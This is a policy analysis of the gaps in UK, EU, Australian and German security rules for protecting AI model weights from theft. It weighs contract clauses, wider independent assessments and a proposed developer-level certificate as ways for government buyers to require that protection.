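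The code is a baseline for all kinds of AI, from a hospital's image classifier to a leading language model, though it isn't meant for academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory. It isn't designed to stop attacks by states, and it doesn't cap outgoing traffic or the number of people who can copy a model. It does recommend limiting how often outsiders can query a model, but this mainly hinders distillation.

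Many of the code's provisions use "shall", the normal word for a requirement in a standard, but they apply only to organisations that want to claim they follow the code. No UK law requires developers to follow it. The European standard that ETSI developed from the UK code is also voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it. The Commission did not request this standard under the AI Act, so following it does not give a developer the automatic presumption of compliance with Article 55.

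The main UK procurement rule on supplier security, PPN 014, calls for Cyber Essentials but not the AI code. G-Cloud 15 requires suppliers to meet AI security requirements that a buyer writes into an individual contract, so a department could name the code or the ETSI standard there. This would be an easy improvement because the department wouldn't have to write its own technical requirements.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also extend the country's security rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A large training cluster in Britain would easily exceed both thresholds. But the bill mainly aims to keep important services running, and its data centre rules don't cover clusters in the United States.

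### Australian and German guidance

Germany doesn't need a national equivalent of Article 55, because the AI Act applies there directly. BSI's AIC4 catalogue covers how a developer builds a model for a particular service, but isn't designed to stop anyone from copying the weights.

The Australian and German cyber security agencies endorsed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published in November 2023. The guidelines warn that an attacker who obtains a model's weights can reconstruct what the model does. They advise developers to protect the model but give little detail on how.

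Australia also helped to write *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a much more specific guide led by the American NSA. It recommends hardening the interfaces to model weights and keeping the weights in a protected vault within a separate, highly restricted zone, or in specialised security hardware. However, the guide is for organisations that run models made by someone else. An Australian department with a model on its own machines should find it useful, but it gives the department no right to ask how the developer protects the original weights.

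### Certifying an organisation's cyber posture

CSA2, the proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, would allow certification of an organisation's "cyber posture", or overall state of security. Like Cyber Essentials, the certificate would cover an organisation, but it would also have legal consequences. According to the European Commission, a company could use it to gain a presumption of compliance with the NIS 2 Directive on the security of important organisations.

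This could bring a training cluster into scope. NIS 2 requires organisations to protect the systems they use for their operations as well as those that deliver their services, and a training cluster is part of an AI developer's operations. But the directive requires measures proportionate to the risk, and it focuses mainly on disruption to the people who depend on a service. A scheme based on it might therefore contain the usual rules on updates, access and incidents, but none on copies of weights.

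The European Commission's explanations leave open whether a company outside the EU could apply. In *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the Commission writes that the scheme would start with entities covered by the NIS 2 directive. The directive includes non-EU cloud providers that offer services in the EU. An American developer that sells an assistant over the internet could reasonably count as one and might then qualify for a certificate. But if only its Dublin subsidiary applied, the certificate would have the same gap as the London subsidiary's Cyber Essentials certificate.

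The Commission intends to request the scheme only after CSA2 becomes law, and ENISA would normally have a year to draft it. Even if CSA2 passes in 2027, a developer is unlikely to hold a certificate under the scheme before 2029.

### Three ways for a buyer to reach the weights

A government can address weight protection when it buys AI, without waiting for new legislation. It can put requirements in the contract, require that an existing assessment cover more of the developer's systems, or buy only from developers that hold a certificate for their weight protection.

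#### A contract clause

A useful clause could require the developer to keep a register of all copies, limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them, and tell the department within five days of discovering a theft. A buyer in the EU could also ask to read the security part of the Model Report. The developer has already written it for the AI Office, so sharing it would take almost no extra work.

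A single department has little bargaining power against a developer with millions of customers. It has even less on a cloud platform, where its contract is with the cloud company, not the developer. A central purchasing agency is in a better position because it can put the same clause in every contract and require suppliers to pass it on to the developer. G-Cloud 15 already requires subcontractors that handle sensitive government data to obtain Cyber Essentials.

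The clause binds only the company that signs, so a department that buys from a London subsidiary would also need a guarantee from the American parent. Compensation would be a weak remedy because the theft of a model usually costs the developer far more than it costs the customer. The right to end the contract is more valuable, although a department that relies on the assistant may be reluctant to exercise that right.

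Developers also have good reason not to send details of their defences to hundreds of customers. They could let a cleared official read the documents at the developer's premises, or give a signed statement on a few specific points. The department would still be relying mostly on the developer's word, so a clause is easy to write but hard to check.

#### A wider assessment

An Australian agency could tell a developer that it will authorise an AI assistant only if the IRAP assessor has examined the training environment. A German buyer could ask for a C5 system description that covers the training environment. In both cases, someone independent of the developer would test the controls, so the buyer would not have to rely on the developer's word.

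Getting this takes more bargaining power than getting a clause, because the developer would have to open its most sensitive systems to an outsider. ASD or BSI could help by changing the rules for every supplier, but either would first have to explain why a service's customers need to know about a cluster that never receives their data. The best reason is that a thief could rehearse attacks on a stolen copy of the model.

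Jurisdiction is also an obstacle. IRAP assessors must be Australian citizens, and the clusters are mostly in the United States. An assessor can check a traffic limit without accessing the weights. But the US order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a developer's lawyers might still hesitate to let a foreign citizen near the machines.

The costs multiply if every country does this separately. Three assessors could examine the same cluster against three lists of controls, none of which contains all the measures needed to protect weights. IRAP and C5 reports also go to customers, and a detailed account of a training cluster's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. The assessor would have to put those findings in a separate document for far fewer readers, and most customers would get only a summary.

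#### A developer-level certificate

Under a developer-level certificate, one body would examine everything that holds a developer's weights, and every government could rely on the result. The cost would be high, especially if testers imitated an intelligence service and tried to steal a model, but the developer would pay it once rather than in each country. Governments could spare small companies by limiting the requirement to the most capable models, as the AI Act does.

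This arrangement is also the best for confidentiality, because the examiners would see the details but buyers would see only the result, the scope and the kind of attacker the developer had prepared for. Spies would target the examiners' files, so the body would need security close to that of the developers it examined.

Governments' bargaining power would depend on how many of them joined. Only a few companies make the leading models, and a country that refused to buy from any of them would mainly hurt its own public services. Those companies would find a shared requirement from the EU, the UK and Australia much harder to ignore, particularly if it were announced a few years in advance.

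No such certificate exists, and someone would have to write the standard for it. The Code of Practice already lists suitable measures but leaves each developer to choose which attacker to defend against. The standard could specify that attacker using RAND's scale. Governments would also need US cooperation, and the United States would probably not welcome foreign inspectors at the clusters of its leading AI companies. It might accept American examiners working to a common standard, with allied governments recognising the results, as already happens with Common Criteria certificates for security products.
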